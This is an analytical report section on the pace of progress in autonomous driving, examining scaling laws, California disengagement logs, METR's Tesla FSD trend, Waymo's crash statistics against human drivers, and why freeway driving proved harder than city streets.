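*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested smaller models in another simulator, some trained by imitating drivers and others by trial and error. With more training data, both kinds collided and left the road less often in unfamiliar scenes. The imitation-trained models' improvement approached a plateau after about 20,000 scenes. Waymo's data contained almost 60 million half-minute segments, so the plateau probably reflects the models or the simulator rather than a general limit on what a machine can learn about driving.

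### Why a power law means rising effort

Under a power law without a constant, the error is E = kx^(−b), where x is the amount of data or compute. Multiplying x by c multiplies the error by c^(−b), whatever the starting value of x. Each doubling of x therefore reduces the error by the same percentage, but requires adding twice as much as the doubling before. These are diminishing returns in the strict sense. If the law also includes a constant such as L∞, the percentage reduction shrinks with each doubling too.

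The exponent determines how much more data is needed to reduce the error. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (2024), a review of many kinds of robot learning, found an average exponent of −0.276 across 131 studies of data scaling, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.317 to −0.236. At that rate, doubling the data reduces the error by about 17%. Halving the error takes about 12 times as much data, or between 9 and 19 times across the interval, and cutting it tenfold takes about 4,200 times as much. The battery learning curve has a similar slope, with prices falling by about 20% for each doubling of total production.

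A heavy tail leads to the same kind of curve. In the earlier formula, an exponent of 0.276 corresponds to a ≈ 1.4. Returns to data therefore still diminish when a system generalises, though generalisation may greatly reduce the data needed to reach a given level of safety. The evidence so far is consistent with such a reduction.

Small differences in the exponent have enormous effects over a long extrapolation. In *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2024), Paul Perrone, who runs a self-driving company, used a power law from reliability engineering to estimate how many test miles it would take to reach one death per 100 million miles. With an exponent of 0.5 he got 4 trillion miles, which is more than Americans drive in a year. With 0.3 he got about 10²¹ miles, which would take Americans hundreds of millions of years to drive.

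These inputs were illustrative assumptions, and Waymo's record contradicts them. Even with the more favourable exponent, Perrone's formula predicts about 1.2 deaths per million miles after 271 million miles. Waymo reports about 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, roughly a hundred times fewer. One reason for the gap is that the formula counts only test miles and leaves out simulation and better sensors and algorithms.

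Scaling studies have a similar limitation, since they hold the method fixed and vary the inputs. Baniodeh and colleagues found that sampling more predictions from one model helped less and less, until switching to a larger model became more efficient. A better training method could likewise start a new, lower curve, which would resemble Kurzweil's cascade of S-curves.

Steady progress is also possible on a single curve if the inputs grow fast enough. With an exponent of 0.276, a company would need to multiply its data by about 4.5 each year to halve its failures every 20 months. Waymo's total driverless mileage grew by about 23% in the second quarter of 2026, a pace that would multiply it by about 2.3 in a year. If Waymo's training data grew at that pace and nothing else improved, its failures would halve about every three years. Faster progress would have to come from better methods, better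 sensors or better-chosen data.

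## Test logs and crash records of self-driving cars

Self-driving companies in the United States have produced two long public records, one of test drivers taking over from the software and one of crashes. The takeover record suggests quick progress until about 2020 and shows very little after that. The crash record shows that Waymo's driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but this advantage barely grew over the 100 million miles they drove in the first half of 2026.

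### What California's test logs recorded

From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its roads to report their mileage and disengagements (takeovers by the safety driver) each year. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), the reports exclude driving in other states, on private roads and in simulation; any system below Level 3; and any service run under a deployment permit, which a company needs to operate commercially. Because of this last exclusion, a company's most reliable driving can disappear from the reports once its cars enter service.

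The table shows the average miles between disengagements for three companies, in years ending in November. General Motors owned Cruise, and Amazon owns Zoox. The 2017 figures come from Insurance Journal (2018), the 2018 figures from Automotive Fleet, the 2020 figures from Crowe's *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (2021), the 2023 figures from The Robot Report, and the 2025 figures from Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers*.

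| Year | Waymo | Cruise | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5,596 | 1,214 | |
| 2018 | About 11,000 | | |
| 2020 | 29,945 | 28,520 | |
| 2023 | | No disengagements reported | |
| 2025 | 19,234 | No longer testing | 60,682 |

Waymo's distance doubled about every 15 months between 2017 and 2020, then fell by a third by 2025. Over the full eight years, it doubled every four and a half years on average. The same column can therefore be used to show fast progress, slow progress or decline, depending on the years chosen.

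Waymo's software almost certainly did not get worse after 2020, because in those years the company began carrying passengers without a driver in San Francisco and Los Angeles. A more likely explanation is that its test drivers spent more of their time in places or vehicles that were not yet ready for service.

Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. In 2025 Zoox drove three times as far between disengagements as Waymo. Zoox had only 20 disengagements, but its underlying average was probably above 39,000 miles between them, so chance does not explain the gap. However, each company chose its own routes and decided what to count as a disengagement. The Robot Report gives the example of a safety driver who takes over from a car that, according to a later simulation, would have coped. Only some companies report such cases.

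Cruise is the clearest example of why a low disengagement count doesn't prove that cars are safe. It reported no disengagements for 2023, the year one of its driverless cars dragged an injured pedestrian about 20 feet and California suspended the company's driverless permits.

Companies that want to look good can also test on easy roads or tell their drivers to wait longer before taking over, though seeking out difficult streets to learn faster will make their figures worse. Consumer Watchdog, an American advocacy group, publicised the results of Nuro, which supplies self-driving technology to Uber, while campaigning against a ballot measure that Uber had filed. Nuro's distance between disengagements had fallen from 2,044 miles in 2024 to 646 in 2025. The totals don't show whether the software became less reliable or Nuro moved to harder roads as it prepared a new vehicle.

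Disengagements also vary greatly in importance. One study of the California data, summarised in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), found about 178 disengagements for every crash, but this ratio does not show how many crashes the safety drivers prevented by taking over.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the data a regulator collects to monitor companies can be accurate and still be unsuitable for ranking them, because nobody controlled where the cars drove or which events the companies recorded.

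California's proposed replacement measures leave less to a company's judgement. One is a count of hard braking, defined as slowing by at least 3 metres per second, with a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on roads with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more. Another is the number of times a driverless test car gets stuck. These counts will still depend on the route, so they will be most useful for tracking one company in one area over time.

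### Did the cars improve during testing?

Yearly averages hide a lot of detail. From December 2017 companies had to give the date of each disengagement, which let statisticians estimate how the rate changed from day to day. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, did this for four companies over the following two years. In their model, the expected number of disengagements for car i on day t is

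λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) × xᵢ(t),

where xᵢ(t) is how far the car drove that day, in thousands of miles, and λ₀(t) is the rate per thousand miles shared by the company's whole fleet. If λ₀ falls over time, the fleet is becoming more reliable. They estimated λ₀ both with standard formulas from software engineering and with a flexible curve that could follow any pattern in the data.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) reanalysed the same records more simply, by totalling each company's disengagements by month and fitting a constant percentage change. The table gives both sets of results. Pony AI is a Chinese-American company that was then testing in California.

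| Company | Miles driven | Disengagements | Rate per 1,000 miles, start to end (Hong and colleagues) | Change per month (2026 reanalysis) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2,710,000 | 224 | 0.1 to 0.05 | −2% |
| Cruise | 1,279,000 | 154 | 0.2 to 0.05 | −7% |
| Pony AI | 191,000 | 43 | 10 to 0.1 | −14% |
| Zoox | 98,000 | 58 | 0.6 throughout | +1% |

Both analyses found clear improvement at Cruise and Pony AI and none at Zoox, but they differ on Waymo, the industry's leader. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as chance alone would predict, perhaps because the routes or the fleet kept changing. Once the 2026 analysis allowed for this, Waymo's improvement was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Even with two years and 2.7 million miles of data, the 95% range runs from a rate that halved every 13 months to one that slowly rose, which is too wide to tell rapid progress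 from none.

Pony AI's hundredfold improvement is less impressive than it looks because its starting rate was based on very little driving. For the first 200 days, all of its disengagements came from two cars that drove few miles, so a few early problems produced a very high rate. The later rate of about 0.1 disengagements per thousand miles is more reliable because it is based on more driving.

### METR's estimate for Tesla FSD

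California's logs leave out Tesla FSD because it is a Level 2 system that the driver must supervise. The best public data on FSD come from its users through Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines surveys with records from two independent apps. In July 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, used these data to compare progress in driving with progress in other fields.

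METR usually measures an AI system by its 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes in half of its attempts. Task length is the time a skilled human takes. On software tasks, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the measure to nine existing datasets, including the Tesla records, to see whether software was unusual.

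For driving, METR treated an hour without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task. It discarded software versions with too few city or highway miles and weighted the two kinds of road equally. It then converted distance to time by assuming speeds of 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways. So a version that averages 100 miles between disengagements, half on each kind of road, would average 150 minutes between them.

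That average is longer than the 50% horizon. The formula for completed trips, e^(−d/m), also works with time t in place of distance and the average time between disengagements, k, in place of m. Setting it to one half gives

t = k ln 2 ≈ 0.69k,

so the horizon in the example is 104 minutes. Neither the assumed speeds nor the factor of ln 2 has much effect on the rate of progress, since they change the early and late versions by about the same proportion.

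METR found that Tesla FSD's horizon doubled about every 20 months. At that rate, a tenfold gain, or about 3.3 doublings, takes about 5.5 years. The same gain in software tasks takes 1.9 years if the horizon doubles every seven months and 1.1 years if it doubles every four months. The horizon grew more slowly in driving than in any other field METR examined, but METR saw no sign that growth was falling below an exponential in any of them.

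Owners choose when to switch the system on, and METR noted that they may use it only where they expect it to work. This could bias the trend in the data in either direction. As the software improves, owners may trust it more and take over less readily, which would exaggerate progress, or they may try it on harder roads, which would hide some of the progress.

METR was more concerned that Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla. A trend based on Tesla describes one company's camera-based driver assistance, not the best self-driving technology of the time. METR could not use Waymo instead because the company does not publish suitable data. Waymo had claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, but METR was unsure how to interpret that.

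The comparison with software is also uneven because most of METR's other data came from benchmarks, while the Tesla figures came from ordinary roads. METR expects benchmarks to be easier than real work and easier for developers to improve on, so some of the gap between doubling times of 20 months and seven may come from the difference between tests and real use rather than from anything peculiar to driving. Waymo's logs from 2017 to 2020, which also came from real roads, gave a fairly similar doubling time of 15 months.

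### Waymo's driverless service

When nobody sits in the driver's seat, there are no takeovers of this kind to count, so mileage and crashes become the main evidence. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. The table gives the driverless miles for each year, calculated from figures in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) and from Waymo's published figures.

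| Year | Driverless miles (million) | New city in the record |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.07 | Phoenix |
| 2021 | 0.3 | |
| 2022 | Under 1 | San Francisco |
| 2023 | 9 | Los Angeles |
| 2024 | 40 | Austin |
| 2025 | 120 | |
| 2026, first half | 100 | Atlanta |

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 92 million miles in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The company also operates in other cities, including Miami, which its crash analysis does not yet cover.

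Yearly mileage rose more than fourfold in 2024 and threefold in 2025, and it will rise by about two-thirds in 2026 if the second half of the year matches the first. Most of the recent growth has come from new places. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) gives the total to September 2025, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the total to December, 170.7 million. Together with Waymo's later figures, these totals show that the cars drove about 44 million miles in the four older cities in the last quarter of 2025 and about 47 million in the second quarter of 2026.

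Passenger numbers show a similar slowdown. Waymo's weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, so they were doubling every five months. eWeek calculated that they could reach a million by early 2026 at that rate. *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026) put the figure at more than half a million in November 2026, so the last doubling took up to 19 months.

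This is a slowdown in the growth of a taxi company, which has to buy cars, build depots and find customers, so it is poor evidence about the software. Demand was still strong at the end of 2025. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, which displays data from California's transport regulator, shows 3.9 million ride requests in the state in the last quarter of that year, 40% more than in the previous quarter.

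### How Waymo's crash record compares with human drivers

Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes that involve self-driving systems. Waymo compares its reports with human driving using police records and mileage estimates for the counties where its cars operate. It excludes freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile.

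About 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo divides the recorded human rate by 0.68. It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, so a collision between two human drivers adds two to the human count. Counting it only once would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

The table shows how the main comparisons changed as mileage grew. The first two rows come from studies that Waymo researchers published in a peer-reviewed journal, and the others come from updates to the company's website.

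| Driverless miles (million) | Published or updated to | Fewer injury crashes | Fewer serious-injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | 2024 | 80% | |
| 56.7 | 2025 | | 85% |
| 170.7 | December 2025 | 82% | 92% |
| 220.6 | March 2026 | 82% | 94% |
| 271.3 | June 2026 | 82% | 95% |

The 56.7-million-mile study also found 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 82% fewer with cyclists, 82% fewer with motorcyclists, and 96% fewer at junctions. In the latest update, Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. Over 271 million miles, those rates amount to about 180 crashes for Waymo's cars and more than 1,000 for human drivers.

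Insurance claims show a similar result and avoid the problem of unreported crashes between human drivers. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers in the same areas. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with drivers of recent models, which have newer safety equipment.

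Waymo employees wrote the main studies, and only Waymo knows exactly how far its cars have driven. Lin and colleagues describe this as a tension between access and independence, because the company with the best data also has the most to gain from the result. Waymo lets outsiders check part of its work by publishing its mileage and identifying each crash report it uses. For Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, for example, a reporter read the reports of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag.

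The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Teoh and colleagues at the institute took all the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes on public roads, and read the remaining 736. They judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police after each crash, and discarded 78% as too minor. Many of those were scrapes that a human driver would never report.

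That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The human rate in the same areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own estimate, although the IIHS made no adjustment for unreported human crashes. The IIHS still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that nobody can calculate such a rate for other companies, because they don't publish their driverless miles.

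### How much the benchmark matters

The two analyses agree overall but differ sharply in San Francisco.

| San Francisco | Waymo's cars (per million miles) | Human drivers (per million miles) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes, Waymo's method | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Injury crashes, IIHS | 0.31 | 1.27 | −76% |
| All crashes worth reporting, IIHS | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |

Waymo's estimate of the human injury rate is five times the IIHS's. The allowance for unreported crashes raises Waymo's estimate by a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from geography, since the IIHS used the whole urban area, including quieter suburbs, while Waymo's method concentrates on the streets its cars use. Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, because its cars mostly drove in the densest parts of the region, but it depends on more assumptions. Without the allowance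 for unreported crashes, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would shrink from 82% to about 74%.

Empty cars make the injury figures look better too. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS's 64 crashes had nobody inside, and 81% of the crashes involving empty cars caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those involving occupied cars. Waymo replies that airbag crashes have also fallen by 82%, a measure that does not depend on whether anyone is in its car. That is a good answer, but the IIHS's figure of 68% for all police-reportable crashes serves the same purpose and is more cautious.

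The average for human drivers is also a low standard in one respect, because it includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is the right benchmark for judging what happens when Waymo's cars replace ordinary traffic, but beating that average does not show that the cars drive better than a sober, attentive person. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies automated vehicles, told Sataua that expanding the service would require cars that are "magnitudes safer" than people.

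Remote help from staff also complicates the comparison. Reimer argues that a car that depends on it is "highly automated" but not autonomous. Passengers and pedestrians care about the safety of the whole service, so it makes sense to include that help in the crash rate. But the crash rate is an incomplete measure of progress in the software unless Waymo also publishes how often its cars request advice. A company's staff could help its cars less and less while the crash rate stayed steady, and crash statistics would not show that the software had improved.

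### Has the crash rate kept falling?

Few sources break crash records down by year. In the IIHS data, Waymo's rate fell by a third, from 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, and it fell in both Phoenix and San Francisco. These figures are based on 63 crashes, though, and a change of that size could easily be chance. The rate of injury crashes fell further, from 0.66 to 0.20, but this is based on only 14 crashes.

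Since then, Waymo's advantage over human drivers in injury crashes has stayed at 82%, which is a plateau, at least over the past year. The figure covers all of Waymo's driverless miles, but older data could not mask much recent progress, because the first half of 2026 supplied more than a third of the total. For the overall figure to stay at 82%, the reduction over those 100 million miles must have been between roughly 81% and 83%, assuming that the human benchmark did not change much.

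The reported reduction in serious-injury crashes grew from 92% in December 2025 to 95% in June 2026, but the published percentages imply a total of only about three such crashes at both dates. The percentage improved because the cars drove further without another serious crash. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and leaves out any case whose report it has not yet obtained, so the latest count may rise.

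A breakdown by type of crash may help explain why the injury rate has stopped falling. The table compares the number of injury crashes Waymo had up to June 2026 with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Type of crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|
| At a junction | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
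| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Waymo has nearly eliminated the crashes that a careful driver can avoid. Almost half of the remaining crashes are rear-end collisions, and in most of these another driver probably hit the Waymo. In the IIHS study, the Waymo was the front car in 13 of the 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes, and the researchers thought it was clearly or possibly the main cause of only 10 of its 64 crashes. Better software can do little to prevent another driver from hitting a Waymo that is stopped at a red light.

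The total crash rate therefore has a floor, and Waymo's cars may be close to it even as their driving continues to improve. The rate of crashes that the software causes would measure progress much better, but Waymo does not publish it, saying that fault is a legal question.

California's figures for minor collisions do not show continued improvement either. According to Robotaxi Tracker, Waymo's cars had 7.1 collisions per 100,000 trips in the last quarter of 2025, 0.9 more than before. But Waymo began offering longer trips on freeways in California that November, so the rate per trip may have risen even if the rate per mile did not.

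### Tesla and the Chinese operators

Tesla started carrying paying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, and in January 2026 it began offering some rides there with no employee in the car. That was more than five years after Waymo began driverless service, though Tesla's cars are cheaper and rely on cameras alone. If METR's trend is right, Tesla FSD would have become about eight times as reliable in those five years. Tesla does not publish its driverless mileage, so readers cannot calculate a crash rate from its reports to compare with Waymo's.

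China has the only other driverless services of comparable size. Baidu, which runs the largest, reported more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, as many as Waymo had provided six months earlier. Baidu reached this scale with different software and in very different traffic, which makes it less likely that Waymo's success depends on unusually favourable American streets, though ride counts are not evidence about crash rates.

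Chinese companies seem to have a cost advantage. According to The Irish Times' *Big reduction in costs could see explosion of robot car services*, Waymo has put the cost of its fully equipped cars at up to $200,000, while Pony AI says its seventh-generation robotaxi costs $40,000. Martyn Briggs, an analyst at Bank of America, told the newspaper that Pony AI's figure may leave out research and development. He also said that the price of lidar, the laser sensor that most self-driving cars use, halved from 2022 to 2023 and again in 2024, mainly because of Chinese manufacturers.

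### Money, cost and regulation

Lack of money explains little of the delay. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on Cruise between 2016 and 2024, and Ford and Volkswagen together put several billion more into Argo AI, another developer. Money did determine which companies survived. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI in October 2022, when Ford concluded that profitable driverless cars were still a long way off. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis in December 2024, citing the "considerable time and resources needed to scale the business", as NBC Bay Area reported. Ford and General Motors both shifted to driver assistance, which they could sell immediately.

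These failures are fairly good evidence that progress took more effort than investors had expected. They are weaker evidence of diminishing returns, because nobody has published how much reliability improved with each billion dollars spent. Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February 2026, more than General Motors had spent on Cruise in eight years. Much of that money will pay for cars and expansion into new cities rather than better software, so it would be hard to tell even from complete accounts whether each improvement costs more than the last.

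Closures may also have slowed the industry by taking test cars off the road. Companies drove 4.5 million test miles in California in the year to November 2024, about half as many as the year before, according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). Cruise's departure probably accounts for much of the drop. The total rose back above 9 million the following year.

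The price of the cars explains slow expansion better than it explains the late start. If a $200,000 car lasts 250,000 miles, it costs 64 cents a mile more than a $40,000 car that lasts as long. Briggs estimates that the driver accounts for about 52% of the cost of a taxi journey, or $1.56 a mile if the journey costs $3 a mile. Removing the driver would therefore cover the extra cost of the car, unless remote staff, cleaning and repairs used up the difference. In 2015 the service was impossible at any price, because no company had a car that could safely carry the public without a driver.

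Regulation has limited self-driving cars in some places. Europe still requires a safety driver, according to The Irish Times, and California has twice restricted Waymo's freeway driving in 2026. Crashes have had a greater effect. Teoh and colleagues note that a single crash ended Cruise's programme in 2023, and that another, in which a test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, ended Uber's. A company that could lose its programme after one crash has good reason to expand slowly, even if its cars are safer than human drivers.

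Phoenix provides the best test of these explanations. Arizona placed few legal obstacles on Waymo, and its parent company, Alphabet, was one of the richest in the world. Yet Waymo's cars drove only 74,000 driverless miles there in 2020, about as far as six ordinary American cars travel in a year. In 2024 they drove 20.9 million. Neither the law nor Waymo's funding changed nearly enough to explain a 280-fold increase, so the main constraint before 2020 was probably the reliability of the technology, along with the time Waymo took to become confident in it.

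## Highway driving compared with city driving

Cars were steering themselves on freeways in the 1990s with a human ready to take over, yet the first large driverless taxi service began on city streets. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 but did not take passengers on freeways until November 2025. In 2026 it had to suspend freeway service twice, while continuing to operate on city streets.

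Few people in the industry expected this order. Companies had long assumed freeways would be "the easy part" because they have no jaywalkers and no turns across oncoming traffic, wrote the journalist Andrew Hawkins, quoted in Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026). Lee (2025), in *Waymo is finally ready for freeway service*, explains that building a system that drives on freeways under supervision is fairly easy, but removing the supervisor is very difficult. Google's project had a supervised freeway system by 2013. When Waymo opened its public freeway service twelve years later, its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called driverless freeway operation "easy to conceive, yet hard to truly master", according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*.

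Waymo had good commercial reasons to want its taxis on freeways much earlier. In 2023 a YouTuber raced one of them against a Tesla across 21 miles of greater Phoenix. The Tesla took the interstate and arrived in about 26 minutes, while the Waymo kept to ordinary streets and took nearly 55.

### The two tasks, part by part

| Part of the task | City streets | Highways |
|---|---|---|
| Other road users | Pedestrians, cyclists, buses, cars | Mostly cars and trucks |
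| Junctions | Traffic lights, stop signs, turns across traffic | Merges and exits |
| Surprises | Frequent, mostly at low speed | Rare, mostly at high speed |
| Usual speed | 25 to 45 mph | 55 to 75 mph |
| Distance needed to stop | About 15 m from 25 mph | About 75 m from 65 mph |
| Where a car can stop in trouble | At the kerb, or briefly in its lane | On the shoulder, if there is one |

Highways are simpler in their traffic and layout, but cities are easier in almost everything that depends on speed. The distance a car needs to stop is

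d = vt + v²/(2a),

where v is its speed, t the time it takes to react and a its deceleration. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, a car at 25 mph travels 6 metres before it brakes and another 9 while braking. At 65 mph it travels 15 metres and then 60. On a wet road that halves the deceleration, the total from 65 mph is about 135 metres.

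The sensors therefore have to recognise a hazard five times as far away. This is more than five times as hard, because the number of laser points that land on an object and the area it covers in a camera image both fall with the square of its distance. A tyre in the road 75 metres ahead gives the software about a twenty-fifth of the detail it would at 15 metres.

Acting on such faint evidence causes false alarms. Braking for a plastic bag on a quiet street annoys a taxi's passenger, but braking hard for one on a freeway may get the car hit from behind at high speed. Making the car less ready to brake doesn't solve this, because ignoring a real obstacle is also worse at 65 mph. For example, Waymo told the regulator in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on higher-speed roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping.

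A driverless car also needs somewhere safe to stop when it cannot continue. On a city street, it can usually stop and wait for advice from remote staff. On a freeway, a stationary car in a lane is a serious hazard, and a car moving at 65 mph covers 290 metres in the ten seconds it might take someone to look at the problem. Stopping can cause problems in the city too. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped at dark traffic lights and added to the traffic jams.

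A human supervisor handles most of the highway's rare, fast emergencies. People are good at noticing that something far ahead looks wrong, and they can take over before the car has to decide where to stop. Supervised systems therefore benefited from the highway's simple layout without having to handle these emergencies, which a driverless car must handle itself.

### Failures per mile, per hour and per crash

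In human crash records, the size of the gap between motorways and urban roads depends heavily on the measure used. In Britain's official statistics for 2022, motorways carried about 21% of traffic and accounted for about 4% of casualties (people killed or injured) and 6% of deaths. Urban roads carried about 35% of traffic and accounted for about 62% of casualties and 36% of deaths. Rural roads made up the rest. The table compares motorways with urban roads, assuming average speeds of 60 mph on motorways and 20 mph in towns.

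| Measure | Urban roads compared with motorways |
|---|---|
| Casualties per mile | 9 times as many |
| Deaths per mile | 3.6 times as many |
| Casualties per hour | 3 times as many |
| Deaths per hour | 1.2 times as many |
| Deaths per casualty | 0.4 times as many |

Measured by deaths, motorways look far safer per mile but hardly safer per hour. A motorway casualty is about two and a half times as likely to be fatal, which is unsurprising because a car has nearly seven times as much kinetic energy at 65 mph as at 25 mph. In the United States, interstates carry about a quarter of all vehicle miles but account for roughly one road death in eight, so their death rate per mile is also low, at about half the national average.

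Suppose a self-driving system makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 miles, both in the city and on the highway. At average speeds of 20 mph and 60 mph, that is one mistake every 500 hours in the city and every 167 hours on the highway. The highway mistakes are also more likely to kill someone. For these mistakes to cause the same number of deaths per mile on both, a company would have to make the system more reliable on highways before removing the driver.

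Showing that self-driving cars are as safe as human drivers takes more miles on highways. On the average American road, it takes some 250 million miles without a death. Interstates have about half as many deaths per mile, so they require about 500 million. A test fleet covers highway miles about three times as fast as city miles, but many of those miles are uneventful. Mileage totals that mix the two kinds of road can make a fleet look more thoroughly tested than it is.

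METR's trend for Tesla FSD also combines city and highway driving. At the speeds METR assumed, a version that went 100 miles between disengagements on both kinds of road would last 200 minutes in the city and 100 on the highway. The doubling every 20 months could therefore come from steady progress on both or quick progress on one and slow on the other.

### Eyes-off cars

Carmakers took a different approach to highway driving, selling cars that let the owner look away from the road under narrow conditions. These are Level 3 systems on SAE's scale, so the driver must take over when alerted. The stopping distances in the table use the same assumptions as before.

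| System | Year | Where | Top speed (mph) | Stopping distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Traffic Jam Pilot | 2021 | Japan | 31 | 21 |
| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | 2022 | Germany | 37 | 28 |
| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | 2023 | California and Nevada | 40 | 32 |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | 2024 | Germany | 37 | 28 |
| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot, updated | 2025 | Germany | 59 | 63 |

Most of the carmakers' highway systems worked only in traffic jams. The carmakers had chosen highways for their simple layout, then avoided the main difficulty of driving on them, high speed. Waymo started at the speeds of ordinary streets, perhaps for much the same reason. Both approaches kept stopping distances short, so the carmakers' decision to begin on highways and Waymo's decision to begin in cities are much less contradictory than they appear.

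Regulation held the carmakers back at first. United Nations rules, which Germany and Japan follow, capped such systems at 37 mph until January 2023, when the limit rose to 81 mph. Mercedes took about two more years to reach 59 mph, and even then the car had to follow another vehicle in the slow lane. The rules also give the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car automatically begins to stop. A car travels 167 metres in that time at 37 mph and 361 metres at 81 mph, so the faster system must handle a much longer stretch of road alone.

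The products have not sold well. Honda leased only 100 cars with its system and soon stopped making the model. Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class introduced in January 2026, citing modest demand and high costs, and switched to a supervised system that also works on city streets. It still aims to offer eyes-off driving at 81 mph by the end of the decade. In the United States, Drive Pilot had cost about $2,500 a year, a high price for a system that let drivers watch films in traffic jams. These withdrawals show that a partial solution can be worth little to buyers, but they are fairly weak evidence about the technology, since a system that worked at full motorway speed would have been worth much more.

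In December 2025, China's government approved two Level 3 cars for specific stretches of road, one in Chongqing at up to 31 mph and one in Beijing at up to 50 mph.

### Driverless trucks

Aurora, an American company that automates heavy trucks, seems to be the best counterexample to the idea that highways are too hard to automate. In spring 2025 it began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston at full highway speed without anyone driving. Long-distance trucks spend most of their time on interstates, and Aurora's trucks could start and finish at depots close to the highway.

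The stopping problem is worse for trucks. American rules require most loaded tractor-trailers to be able to stop from 60 mph within 250 feet, a deceleration of about 4.7 metres per second squared. A truck that just meets the standard needs about 104 metres to stop from 65 mph, compared with 75 metres for the car. Aurora addressed this with a laser sensor that it says can detect objects more than 450 metres away, or about 15 seconds of travel at that speed.

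Aurora also limited its trucks at first to one route, in daylight and good weather, and began driving at night some months later. Even so, the trucks' manufacturer soon asked Aurora to put a person back in the driver's seat. Aurora agreed, but said the person would only observe. When a truck breaks down beside an American highway, its driver must set out warning triangles. A driverless truck cannot do this, so Aurora had to persuade the regulator to accept flashing lights on the cab instead.

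By early 2026 Aurora had reported about 250,000 driverless miles and no crashes that it blamed on its system. That is too little driving to compare with human drivers, because a fleet would need to drive about 1.6 million miles without a reported crash to show that its crash rate is below the national average. Waymo's whole fleet drives 250,000 miles in about half a day, so it would soon encounter problems that a handful of trucks might not encounter for years.

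### Waymo's freeway service

Waymo prepared for freeways slowly. Its taxis in Los Angeles avoided them until January 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025), and for more than a year the company carried only employees and their guests on freeway trips. To gather enough examples of crashes, system failures and unusual manoeuvres, Waymo drove millions of miles on public roads, closed courses and simulated roads, and created artificial variations of the situations it had recorded, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*.

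Waymo began public freeway rides in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area on November 12, 2025, as announced in *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025). Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025) reported that the service would run 24 hours a day, at first for passengers who had signed up to try new features. Using freeways halved the journey time on some trips. Waymo later added Miami and Austin, which brought freeway rides to five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

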